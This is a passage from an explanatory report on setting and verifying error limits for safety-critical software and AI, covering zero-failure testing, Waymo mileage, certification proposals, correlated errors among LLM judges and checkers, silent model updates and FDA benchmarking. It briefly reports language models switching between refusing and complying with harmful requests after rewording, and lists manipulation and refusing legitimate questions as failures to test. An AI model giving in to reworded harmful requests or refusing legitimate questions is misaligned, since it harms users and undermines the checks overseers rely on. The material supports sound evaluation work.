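Testing for 3,400 years is impossible, and running many copies at once does not always shorten the test enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that must have no more than a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing on a ten-hour flight. A computer that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 computers on test, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

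Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell as programmers removed its faults. The programmers would have had to remove 23 faults to reach the required rate, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. The worst faults tend to appear early, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

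Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, came to the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief and updates it as evidence arrives. If the observer starts with no useful knowledge and sees a program run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

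A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. An observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure to conclude that it had an even chance of lasting a billion more.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure rule to driverless cars. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show a rate no higher than that, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of non-stop driving. To have an 80% chance of showing that they are safer than human drivers, they would need about 11 billion miles if their true death rate were 20% lower, and 215 billion if it were 5% lower.

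Limits on the worst harms are the hardest to verify because those harms are the rarest. Less serious harm is much easier to measure. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a vehicle matches the human rate of reported injuries.

### Other sources of evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before testing it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, a method for combining limited earlier evidence with test results. Suppose a company's earlier work justifies 90% confidence that its car causes fewer than 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, ten times better than the limit of 10⁻⁷. The cautious assumption is that, if this belief is wrong, the true rate is just above the limit. The company then needs about 8.3 million hours without a death to reach 95% confidence that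 the car meets the limit, instead of 30 million. It would need no testing if its earlier work had already justified 95% confidence.

That last result shows how much depends on the source of the initial confidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all of *n* earlier projects, someone with no other information should put its chance of succeeding again at (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten justify only about 92% confidence, and only if the new project is similar to the old ones. Few AI developers have ten comparable systems whose low failure rates they have confirmed in use.

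Proof can reduce the testing needed to show that a program meets a threshold. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) shows that if analysis guarantees correct results on some of a program's inputs, testers can concentrate on the rest. If the guaranteed inputs make up 99.9% of actual use, showing that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per run takes about 3 million test runs instead of 3 billion. This works better for conventional programs than for large neural networks, which are still too complex for exact proofs of this kind.

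A second safeguard can also reduce the testing needed. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 demands, and they fail independently, both fail on the same demand once in a million. The operator can test each on about 3,000 demands, whereas testing the pair as a whole would take 3 million. Without evidence of independence, however, the operator can only assume that the pair fails at most once in 1,000 demands, because the second safeguard might fail every time the first does. *R-BED* (2026) recommends using this pessimistic figure whenever the dependence is unknown.

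Butler and Finelli cite an experiment that supports this caution. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that two safeguards rarely fail together can take as much testing as showing that a single safeguard is extremely reliable. Pointing to a physical difference between them, such as the one between a mechanical float switch and a camera at the fuel depot, is more convincing.

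Simulation provides far more hours. A company with 10,000 computers could simulate 30 million hours of driving in about four months, even at normal speed. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that when simulation is easy, the doubt shifts to whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results can be trusted. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out a situation that causes the car to kill someone once every 100,000 hours. That possibility alone adds 10⁻⁷ expected deaths per hour, which equals the whole limit.

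Littlewood and Strigini also argue that the lowest failure rate a company can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence. British nuclear guidelines cited in their 1993 paper did set a fixed limit, barring anyone from assuming that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to have a separate safeguard. This rule seems sensible for AI too, because it keeps designers from relying on a figure that nobody can check.

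### Staged release

A company can also release a system to a few users, monitor it and expand only if the results are good. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies and rules that change as evidence accumulates.

Staged release limits the harm done while a company is still learning whether its system meets the threshold. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars is ten times as dangerous as the limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. If it drove 30 million hours before the company checked the results, it would kill about 30 people. If the company watched closely, it could stop after the first death, which would come after about a million hours on average. Staged release protects people only if the company is willing to stop, because expanding slowly does not make each hour of driving safer.

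Waymo has now driven about as far as Kalra and Paddock thought impractical for a test fleet. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reported the company's total of 271 million miles in September, and Waymo adds about 50 million miles every quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). But these miles included at least one death. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Nobody blamed the Waymo, but the death still counts because the human death rate also includes crashes in which a driver was not at fault. A single death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million, which Waymo could reach in about ten more months. More deaths would raise the required distance further.

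The same approach suits software whose errors can be reversed. The hospital could let its program sort letters while staff keep reading every one, and stop the double reading only after the program has sorted enough letters without an error. This approach is a poor way to test a system whose first failure could be catastrophic.

### What the calculation assumes

The zero-failure rule is reliable only if the test cases come from real use, the errors are independent, the system stays the same and the labels are correct. These assumptions often fail for AI systems.

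An error rate measured in one place may not hold in another. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports that an independent study found Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, but that the result was different in Austin. A city considering driverless taxis should therefore ask for results from streets like its own.

**Independent errors.** A company might test invoice-reading software on 3,000 invoices and find no errors. If errors are independent from one invoice to the next, the company can claim that the software fails on fewer than 0.1% of invoices. But if the invoices come from only 30 suppliers, and the software reads each supplier's layout either always correctly or always wrongly, the company has tested only 30 independent cases. It can then claim only that the software fails on fewer than 10% of layouts.

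**An unchanged system.** *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that tests support a claim about a system only if they use the same version of the software. Many companies build products on someone else's language model, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) warns that the owner may update the model without notice. If that happens after 2,000 of the hospital's letters, those letters are not direct evidence about the updated model. They may still justify some initial confidence in it, but even a small correction can introduce a new fault.

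**Correct labels.** Reviewers have to judge whether each answer is right, and their errors distort the measured error rate. If the hospital's reviewers notice only half of the software's mistakes, 2,995 letters without a recorded error support a limit of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. If 0.5% of the reviewers' own answers are wrong, perfect software will appear to make about 15 mistakes in 2,995 letters, so the hospital cannot verify a limit of 0.1% until it has better labels.

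Drawing more cases from the same flawed test does not correct any of these problems. The bound becomes tighter, but around the wrong number.

### Levy and Perl's proposal for certification

The AI Act largely leaves it to the provider to set the error limit and choose the test. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that, before testing, a public authority set the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs to which it applies, such as pedestrian images with a certain amount of glare. A statistical tool then calculates an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system passes only if that bound is within the limit.

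The tool needs the system's answers and confidence scores but no access to its internal workings. For a network that detects pedestrians, it works as follows:

1. The tester draws a random set of pedestrian images and keeps those that the network classifies correctly.
2. The tester makes many slightly altered copies of each image, for instance with added glare, and runs them through the network.
3. For each copy, the tool records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer.
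4. The tool checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and mathematically transforms them if they do not. It then uses the curve to calculate how often a score would be high enough to cause a wrong answer.
5. The tool averages the results over all the images and adds a margin for sampling error, using a formula called Hoeffding's inequality.

Levy and Perl illustrate this with an automatic emergency braking system. They take aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour and divide it among glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise from an ageing sensor, according to how often cars encounter each. They call the case study a proof of concept. It describes how a test would run but reports no measured failure rate, so it does not show that any braking system could pass.

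The most serious weakness is that the tool starts from images the network already classifies correctly, so it measures how easily small changes to an image make the network get it wrong. A network that misses 1 pedestrian in 100 under perfect conditions could still pass, because the test leaves out those pedestrians. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the certificate does not cover unfamiliar inputs, such as a woman carrying a mattress if the test images include nobody like her.

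Another problem is that the tool uses the bell curve to estimate the chance of events too rare to appear in the sample. If a wrong answer requires a score six standard deviations above the average, a normal distribution puts the chance at about 1 in a billion. A similar curve with slightly thicker tails (a *t*-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom) puts it at about 1 in 40,000, and a few hundred samples would often be too few to tell the two curves apart. Levy and Perl report that scores from language models frequently fail the check for normality when the text contains typing errors. In one such case, the tool's estimate was still within 0.17 percentage points of the true value. An error of that size is acceptable for a limit of 5%, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a limit of 10⁻⁹.

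Hoeffding's inequality makes very low limits impractical as well. For a margin of *m* at 99% confidence, the tester needs

ln(100) / (2*m*²)

images. A margin of 1 percentage point takes about 23,000 images, and a margin of 10⁻⁹ takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. The zero-failure rule would need 4.6 billion cases for the same limit and confidence. Levy and Perl say that developers can calculate the sample size in advance, but they do not give the result for 10⁻⁹. They would also have to convert a failure rate per altered image into one per hour, with the difficulties described earlier for video frames.

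The division of labor is the best part of the proposal, and it does not depend on this tool. If an authority set a maximum miss rate for cardiac-arrest software, an independent tester could use the zero-failure rule to check whether the software meets it. That would fill much of the gap in the AI Act for narrow uses with modest limits. Sampling alone does not seem workable for a limit as low as 10⁻⁹.

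### What else the stakes can change

When the stakes are higher, an organization usually tightens the error limit. It can also demand more confidence that the system meets the limit, which often requires less additional testing. To show that the error rate is no more than 1%, a tester needs 69 error-free cases at 50% confidence, 299 at 95%, 459 at 99% and 688 at 99.9%. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 1.5 times as many cases, while making the limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for vehicle components, which would be hard to defend for a system that could kill people.

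A higher confidence level protects only against an unlucky sample. If there is a 5% chance that the labels or the mix of cases are badly wrong, raising confidence from 99% to 99.9% achieves little. It would be better to spend the money on a tester with no stake in the result, who can choose the cases, keep them secret from the developer, fix the size of the test in advance and report every attempt. Waymo's own figures suggest that its cars are much safer than human drivers, and an independent study gives outsiders a better reason to believe this. The study found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

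Organizations can also monitor a system more often after release when the stakes are higher. If a system's error rate is 1%, a random sample of 299 cases has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. Suppose a benefits office makes 10,000 decisions a day, and a software update raises the error rate from 0.1% to 1%. If the office checks a random 299 decisions every day, it will probably notice within a day or two, after 100 or 200 wrong decisions. If it checks the same number once a month, it could make 3,000 wrong decisions before it notices. Even at the normal rate, about a quarter of the daily samples will contain an error, so a single error should prompt a closer look before anyone switches the system off.

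## Whether these methods work for a model with no fixed purpose

Safety integrity levels and device classes were designed for equipment with one job. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can do many tasks that its maker has never listed. Someone who wants to extend the older methods to it could argue that a model is a component that sometimes fails, like a valve or an eye test. Engineers could then grade the harm its failures would do, set a permitted failure rate and test whether the model meets it. This argument has six premises:

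1. The maker knows the use, so it can grade the severity of an error.
2. The maker can list the hazards.
3. Testers can tell a correct output from a wrong one.
4. The test cases represent real use.
5. The system stays the same between the test and its use.
6. The safeguards fail independently of one another.

All six are roughly true of the fuel depot's shut-off, provided that it does not share a sensor with the alarm.

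### Knowing the use

Suppose a company runs one public chatbot, and people ask it 10,000 questions a week about recipes, drug doses and legal deadlines. A wrong recipe usually spoils a dinner, a wrong dose can kill a child, and a wrong deadline can cause someone to lose a court case. The figures below, including the tolerable rates, are invented.

| | Recipes | Drug doses | Legal deadlines | All questions |
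|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 7,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong answers | 140 | 10 | 250 | 400 |
| Error rate per answer | 2% | 1% | 12.5% | 4% |
| Tolerable error rate | 5% | 0.1% | 1% | ? |

The average error rate of 4% is twice the rate for recipes, four times the rate for doses and about a third of the rate for deadlines. It would change if people asked different questions, even if the model stayed the same.

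A regulator could set the missing limit by adding up the errors allowed for each use, which gives 371 in 10,000, or 3.7%. The company could then meet the limit by improving only its recipes. Cutting wrong recipes from 140 to 100 would lower the overall rate to 3.6%, but the chatbot would still give ten times as many wrong doses as allowed and more than twelve times as many wrong deadlines.

Holding the whole model to the strictest limit, 0.1%, has the opposite fault. The chatbot could then give only 10 wrong answers in 10,000, but it gives 140 wrong answers about recipes alone. The company would have to withdraw the recipe service even though it is well within the 5% limit for recipes.

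Knowing the topic of a question is not enough to determine how severe an error would be. A nurse who asks about a dose may check the answer in a reference book, while a parent at home at night may not. The EU's accuracy requirement is also difficult to apply to a model with no fixed purpose, because providers have to judge performance against the system's intended purpose, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain.

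The best reply is that somebody often does know the use. A law firm that builds a deadline calculator on a language model knows who will ask, what they will ask and how much harm a mistake would do. The objection therefore rules out grading the model but not the firm's product.

### Listing the hazards

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that what a general-purpose system can do depends on its context, how people prompt it and which tools it can use. The paper finds that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, and that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

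Tools can turn a harmless error into a dangerous one. When a chatbot gives a wrong dose, somebody still has to act on it before it can do harm. If a hospital connects the same model to its ordering system, the wrong dose can become a prescription. The model's maker cannot list that hazard without knowing about the connection.

Defenders of the older methods could answer that organizations can assess each product built on a model, just as engineers assess a bridge without listing all the hazards of steel. A recipe app, for example, could be assessed for undercooked chicken, undeclared allergens, poisonous plants and unsafe home canning. This approach helps identify hazards, but each product needs its own error measurements as well as its own list. An engineer can measure the strength of a type of steel once and use the figure for many bridges, whereas a model's error rate on recipes is a poor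 guide to its error rate on legal deadlines.

Such a list covers mistakes and foreseeable carelessness. People who deliberately use a model to cause harm are a separate problem, because they look for failures the list leaves out.

### Defining a correct answer

Testers can mark a legal deadline right or wrong, but a request for a lentil soup recipe has thousands of good answers. For open-ended questions like this, testers need a standard for what counts as acceptable, and the study of AI scribes described earlier showed how much the choice of standard can change the result.

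Companies often use another language model to judge a model's answers, since having people read every answer would be too slow and expensive. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test of this practice with four reworded versions of a judge's instructions. Human reviewers largely agreed that the versions asked for the same evaluation, but the judges' verdicts often differed between versions. Whether a model meets a company's error limit could therefore depend on how the judge's instructions are worded.

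Models used as judges can also be biased in a predictable direction. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that a judge overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself. When both models make the same mistake, the judge marks the wrong answer as right. An error rate measured this way will tend to be too low, and the mistakes it leaves out are those a second model would not notice either.

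For safety, though, testers only need to define a dangerous answer, which is often much easier than defining a perfect one. There is no single correct recipe for lentil soup, but a food safety specialist can say that a recipe must not tell people to eat raw kidney beans. With legal deadlines, a date that is a week late is worse than one that is a week early, because the early date makes a lawyer hurry while the late one may end the case. A firm could set a loose limit for early dates and a strict one for late dates, and check the dates against the court's rules without asking a model to judge.

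### Testing on realistic cases

Levy and Perl, who proposed the certification scheme in the previous section, argue that current tests are too fragile to support regulation. They write that leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time after trivial changes in wording.

The original study, *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025), is more limited. It tested 11 openly available models on 160 dangerous requests, each in 20 versions that differed only in formatting and in the wording of the instructions around the request. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points between versions, and the largest gap was 20 points, for Mixtral 8x7B. The 11 models were not the leading ones of the time. The figures are gaps between a model's best and worst average scores across the 20 versions, so they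 don't measure the share of requests on which its behavior changed.

The finding still matters for acceptance thresholds, because a developer free to choose the test's wording could have reported a score for Mixtral 20 points higher than a developer who happened to choose the worst version. An outside tester should fix the wording, or use many wordings and report all the results.

Average scores can also hide changes in individual answers. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. After someone rewords the questions, it gets 10 of those 80 wrong and 10 of the other 20 right. Its accuracy is still 80%, but a fifth of the results have changed.

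Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found this pattern in 13 models. They reworded factual and mathematical questions, checked that the meaning stayed the same, and turned off the random variation in the models' answers. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5%. But for up to 23% of questions, depending on the model and the test, a model's most common result across the rewordings differed from its result on the original question. The newest models tested were GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, so current models may be more consistent.

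*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes a more recent experiment in which models had to choose, for example, whether to move a dog or a watercolor out of the rain first. Rewording 262 such questions produced no reliable change in the behavior of four models. This experiment also compared overall rates, so it does not show that each answer stayed the same.

Whether rewording a question matters depends on what the deployer wants to claim. A pharmacy that wants to know its chatbot's average error rate across all customers can sample real questions in the customers' own words, and the average will be fairly stable. But one correct answer about children's paracetamol doesn't show that every parent who asks will get a correct answer. Parents who phrase things unusually may face a higher error rate than the average, which fits the title claim of *Reliability is a user-specific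 property of large language models* (2026). Rewording is also a poor way to enlarge a test, because twenty versions of one question are not independent cases.

Models may also have seen a public test's questions in training. Suppose 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions were in a model's training data. If the model gets all 300 right and 20% of the others wrong, its measured error rate is 14%, although it will get 20% of new questions wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) includes competition problems from 2024 and 2025, partly because older models could not have trained on them. That precaution stops working as soon as a newer model comes out. A law firm can avoid the problem by writing deadline questions from its own recent cases and keeping them private.

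### Keeping the system the same

Unlike the design of a valve, a model that a company rents over the internet can change overnight. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but none gives outsiders a way to verify that the model now answering is the one described in the published safety tests. DeepSeek used the name deepseek-chat for ten successive releases in 19 months. It documented the changes, so a careful customer could have noticed them, but a test from the first month would have revealed little about the model in use in the last month.

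A provider may also change the parts around a model, such as its hidden instructions, its safety filters or the way it routes questions between models, without changing the version name. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default while OpenAI's own service does not, so test results from one may not hold for the other.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) measured how often such changes happen. Every hour for more than four months, they sent a one-letter prompt to 189 access points from 10 providers and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the start of its reply. They found 37 probable changes across seven of the providers. Their method also detects changes in hardware and software, so many of the 37 may not have affected the error rate.

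A change in a model's output may matter in only one of its uses. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a finding that the share of GPT-4's code that would run directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Much of that fall came from formatting marks that the June version put around its code. A programmer reading the answer would hardly have noticed them, but an automated system that ran the code would have stopped working.

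Deployers can do a good deal to detect changes in a model after testing it. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that monitoring one access point hourly costs about $0.14 a year, though only 23% of the access points on a large marketplace return the probabilities this method needs. The hosting company Replicate goes further by labeling each version with a fingerprint calculated from its contents, so customers can confirm that the version they tested is the one in use. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that other companies could do the same.

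*RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on a fixed set of old questions and on a fresh set. It also suggests counting how often the new version chooses a different type of outcome from the old one, such as answering a question that the old version passed to a person. This count is easy to automate, but *RADE* acknowledges that it misses changes in the content of answers. If the old version recommended 500 mg and the new one recommends 5,000 mg, the count does not increase because both versions answered, so the deployer also has to check the content.

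*Test Before You Deploy* proposes that deployers automatically block any update that fails their standards. This works if the provider keeps the old version available. Otherwise, the deployer can only switch to another model or turn the product off, and should plan for that in advance. Contracts can also limit testing, since six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read as doing so.

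### Safeguards that fail together

A common way to make a language model safer is to have a second one check its answers. How much this helps depends on how often both are wrong about the same thing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then the chance that both accept a false claim is

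*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5%, both will be wrong at once 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and up to 5% of the time if they are not. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between their written answers. At that correlation, both models would be wrong about 2.1% of the time.

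Correlated errors weaken the check even more when the models are accurate. If each model accepts 1% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 1 time in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.25, both will accept it about 26 times in 10,000. The checker is needed only for false claims that the first model accepts, and it will accept about a quarter of those, even though it accepts only 1% of false claims overall.

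There is only weak evidence that buying the second model from a different company prevents shared errors. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity, the correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with another way of reading the activity it was slightly higher. Kim and colleagues found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

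Adding more checkers helps less than one would expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. With *k* judges and an average correlation *φ*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391 between judges, which makes nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent votes and even a thousand equivalent to fewer than 2.6. When all nine agreed, their answer matched that of most of 100 human readers 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have matched it 99.99% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which readers disagreed, so unanimous judges may be more reliable on clearer questions.

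Chen tested a much larger group of 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, so no voting scheme could have produced the right answers to them. A calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all the models would fail on only 2.3%. With just 17 such problems the true rate is uncertain, but the gap suggests that a deployer who measures pairs will underestimate how often a whole group fails.

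Chen also found that combining models can help if they fail on different questions, and a deployer can measure this on its own cases before paying for a second model. A deployer can also detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a statement and its opposite, for example whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong about one of them. In written answers, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. It cannot detect a shared error when both models' answers are wrong but consistent.

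A checker can be a conventional system, though, like the factory's light barrier, rather than a language model. A program that counts days on a court calendar will not misinterpret a question the way a language model might.

### Where standards bodies have drawn the line

In June 2026, ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, a guide to managing the risks of medical devices that use machine learning. It explains how to apply ISO 14971, the general risk management standard for medical devices, but excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. BSI's *PD CEN ISO/TS 24971-2 ED1* lists bias, model drift, continuous learning and autonomy among the guide's subjects.

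According to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), the new document does not add any requirements to ISO 14971. A company that puts a language model in a medical device still has to identify the hazards, estimate the risks and decide whether they are acceptable, but because of the exclusion, it has to work out how to do this without the document's guidance.

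ISO's guide excludes products by technology, whereas the six premises would set the boundary slightly differently. The guide excludes even a language model that only checks insulin doses, though such a model has a known use and a short list of hazards. This caution is understandable, because rewording and unannounced updates can affect a narrow product too. But the exclusion does not show that risk management is impossible for such a device.

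Other writers describe similar limits. Ziosi and colleagues observe that most risk management standards for AI were written for narrow systems. Levy and Perl list governing general-purpose models as one of the problems they have not solved.

### What still works

A single error limit does not work for a general-purpose model because it averages over uses with different stakes and assumes that results from one use carry over to another. A deployer that settles on a specific use can grade the harm, list the main hazards, define a dangerous answer and collect realistic test cases. The provider can still change the model, and two models' failures can still be correlated, so the deployer has to deal with those problems separately.

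The fuel depot's method of tracing a limit back to a hazard can then be used much as before. Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses a language model to propose doses and will tolerate one dangerous overdose reaching a patient per million proposals. In tests, the model proposes a dangerous overdose once in 1,000. A safeguard may therefore miss at most

10⁻⁶ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻³,

or 1 overdose in 1,000. A second language model would probably not be good enough, given how often models share errors. A conventional program that compares each proposal with a table of maximum doses might be, because pharmacists can check every entry in the table.

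The pharmacy would still have to look for causes that could make both the model and the program fail. If both take a child's weight from the same record, and somebody has typed 80 kg instead of 8, the model may propose an adult dose and the program may allow it. This is the same kind of problem as the stuck sensor at the depot, and the remedy is similar. For example, a nurse could weigh the child again before giving a high-risk drug.

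The table can also help reveal an unannounced update. At 10,000 proposals a day, the program should block about 10. If it starts blocking 20, the model has probably changed or the pharmacy is seeing different patients, and staff can investigate before the extra overdoses injure anyone. The table will not catch a dose that is too low or a drug that is wrong for the patient, so those hazards need their own limits and safeguards.

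Researchers are trying the same approach in cars. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) offers a pattern for arguing about the limits of language models in a vehicle. Engineers are meant to reuse it for different kinds of failure. Like ISO 26262, the pattern starts from the harm the vehicle could do to people.

All of these protections depend on a deployer having chosen what the model will be used for. When a parent asks a public chatbot how much medicine to give a child, no table of maximum doses limits the answer unless the chatbot's provider has decided to treat drug doses as a separate use.

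## Setting a separate threshold for each use of a general-purpose model

The main alternative to one error limit for a whole model is to set a limit for each use according to what is at stake. The same language model could then have a loose limit for suggesting a rash cream and a strict one for adjusting someone's insulin. The FDA has developed this approach in some detail for medical devices.

### The FDA's two scales

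In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use AI to produce text or other content. The paper is not guidance or policy, proposes no requirements, and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to adopt its ideas. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could take years, as it did after the agency's first discussion paper on AI in 2019.

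The FDA would grade each function of a device by how independently it acts and by how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of independence: information that doesn't direct any action, such as a heart-disease risk score; information that directs an action, such as strongly worded advice to seek emergency care; action under a clinician's supervision; and fully autonomous action.

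The table shows some of the agency's examples, as described in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

| | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Information or advice | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain; how to adjust long-acting insulin |
| Autonomous action | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

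A company could not lower its grade by choosing softer words. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that advice can direct an action without containing the word "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not change this. The FDA is also considering a higher grade for functions whose users cannot check the output, such as many tools for patients. For software that decides whether someone needs urgent care, the FDA would count both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals, because sending everyone to hospital also does harm.

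The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In one of them, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but objects that they give companies and reviewers no consistent basis for placing a device. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It also fears that companies will design products to fall just inside a lower category instead of making them safer.

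The Chamber is right about the criteria. Safety integrity levels have sharp boundaries too, but the fuel depot's engineers could calculate which side of a boundary they were on. Two reasonable people could disagree about whether a chatbot's remark "directs" a patient to do something. Even if they agreed, they would still have no error limit. Covington points out that the FDA does not say how much scrutiny each part of the grid would bring, or how the grid relates to its existing device classes.

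### Ten things to test

The FDA argues that generative AI accepts too many possible inputs for testers to cover a representative sample. It suggests borrowing from the way doctors qualify, with an examination first and supervised practice afterwards. The examination, which it calls benchmarking, would test the finished device and not the language model on its own. Innolitics lists ten elements:

| Group | Element | Examples of what testers would look for |
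|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies | False reassurance, needless alarm |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Giving in to manipulation, refusing legitimate questions |
| Safety | Expressing uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge | Missed drug interactions, old guidelines |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analyzing information | Missing follow-up questions, premature conclusions |
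| Clinical proficiency | Working with numbers | Wrong doses by weight, wrong unit conversions |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Language that patients cannot follow, coercive wording |
| Generalizability | Consistency | Different results after rewording or in long conversations |
| Generalizability | Performance across groups | Worse results for some accents, dialects or literacy levels |
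| Agents only | Planning and acting safely | Unnoticed tool errors, no human checkpoint before an irreversible action |

Manufacturers would use only the elements that matter for their device. Testing each element separately is better than using a single score, because a high mark for politeness could not offset wrong doses, but it takes more cases. To show an error rate below 1% on all ten elements, with a 5% chance of a false pass overall, a company would need about 530 error-free cases for each element, or 5,300 in total.

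The company would still have to choose the 1%. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) criticizes the FDA for not discussing how manufacturers should derive their acceptance criteria, and argues that this question should come first. The agency does suggest some human benchmarks. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes two: a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, and "a median clinician in practice".

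The median clinician is a fairly low standard for a patient who already has a good doctor, because about half of clinicians do better, but it may be a high one for someone who would otherwise see no clinician. According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA also asks whether to compare a device with the care people would get without it, including none at all. That comparison helped justify IDx-DR's miss rate, and it seems the most useful of the three, provided the device does not draw people away from better care.

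After the examination, the company would confirm that the device works in practice. Innolitics describes five methods, in order of increasing rigor:

1. Run the device on records of real patients.
2. Run it alongside real care but hide its output from staff, which the FDA calls shadow deployment.
3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its handling of real cases.
5. Run a prospective study, sometimes a randomized trial.

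A low-risk device might need only the first or second. These would reveal many wrong answers, but not what people do with the answers. In the Copenhagen trial, dispatchers sometimes ignored correct warnings, which a shadow deployment could not have detected.

### Whether monitoring can replace evidence before release

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The company would repeat the benchmark tests at intervals, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance.

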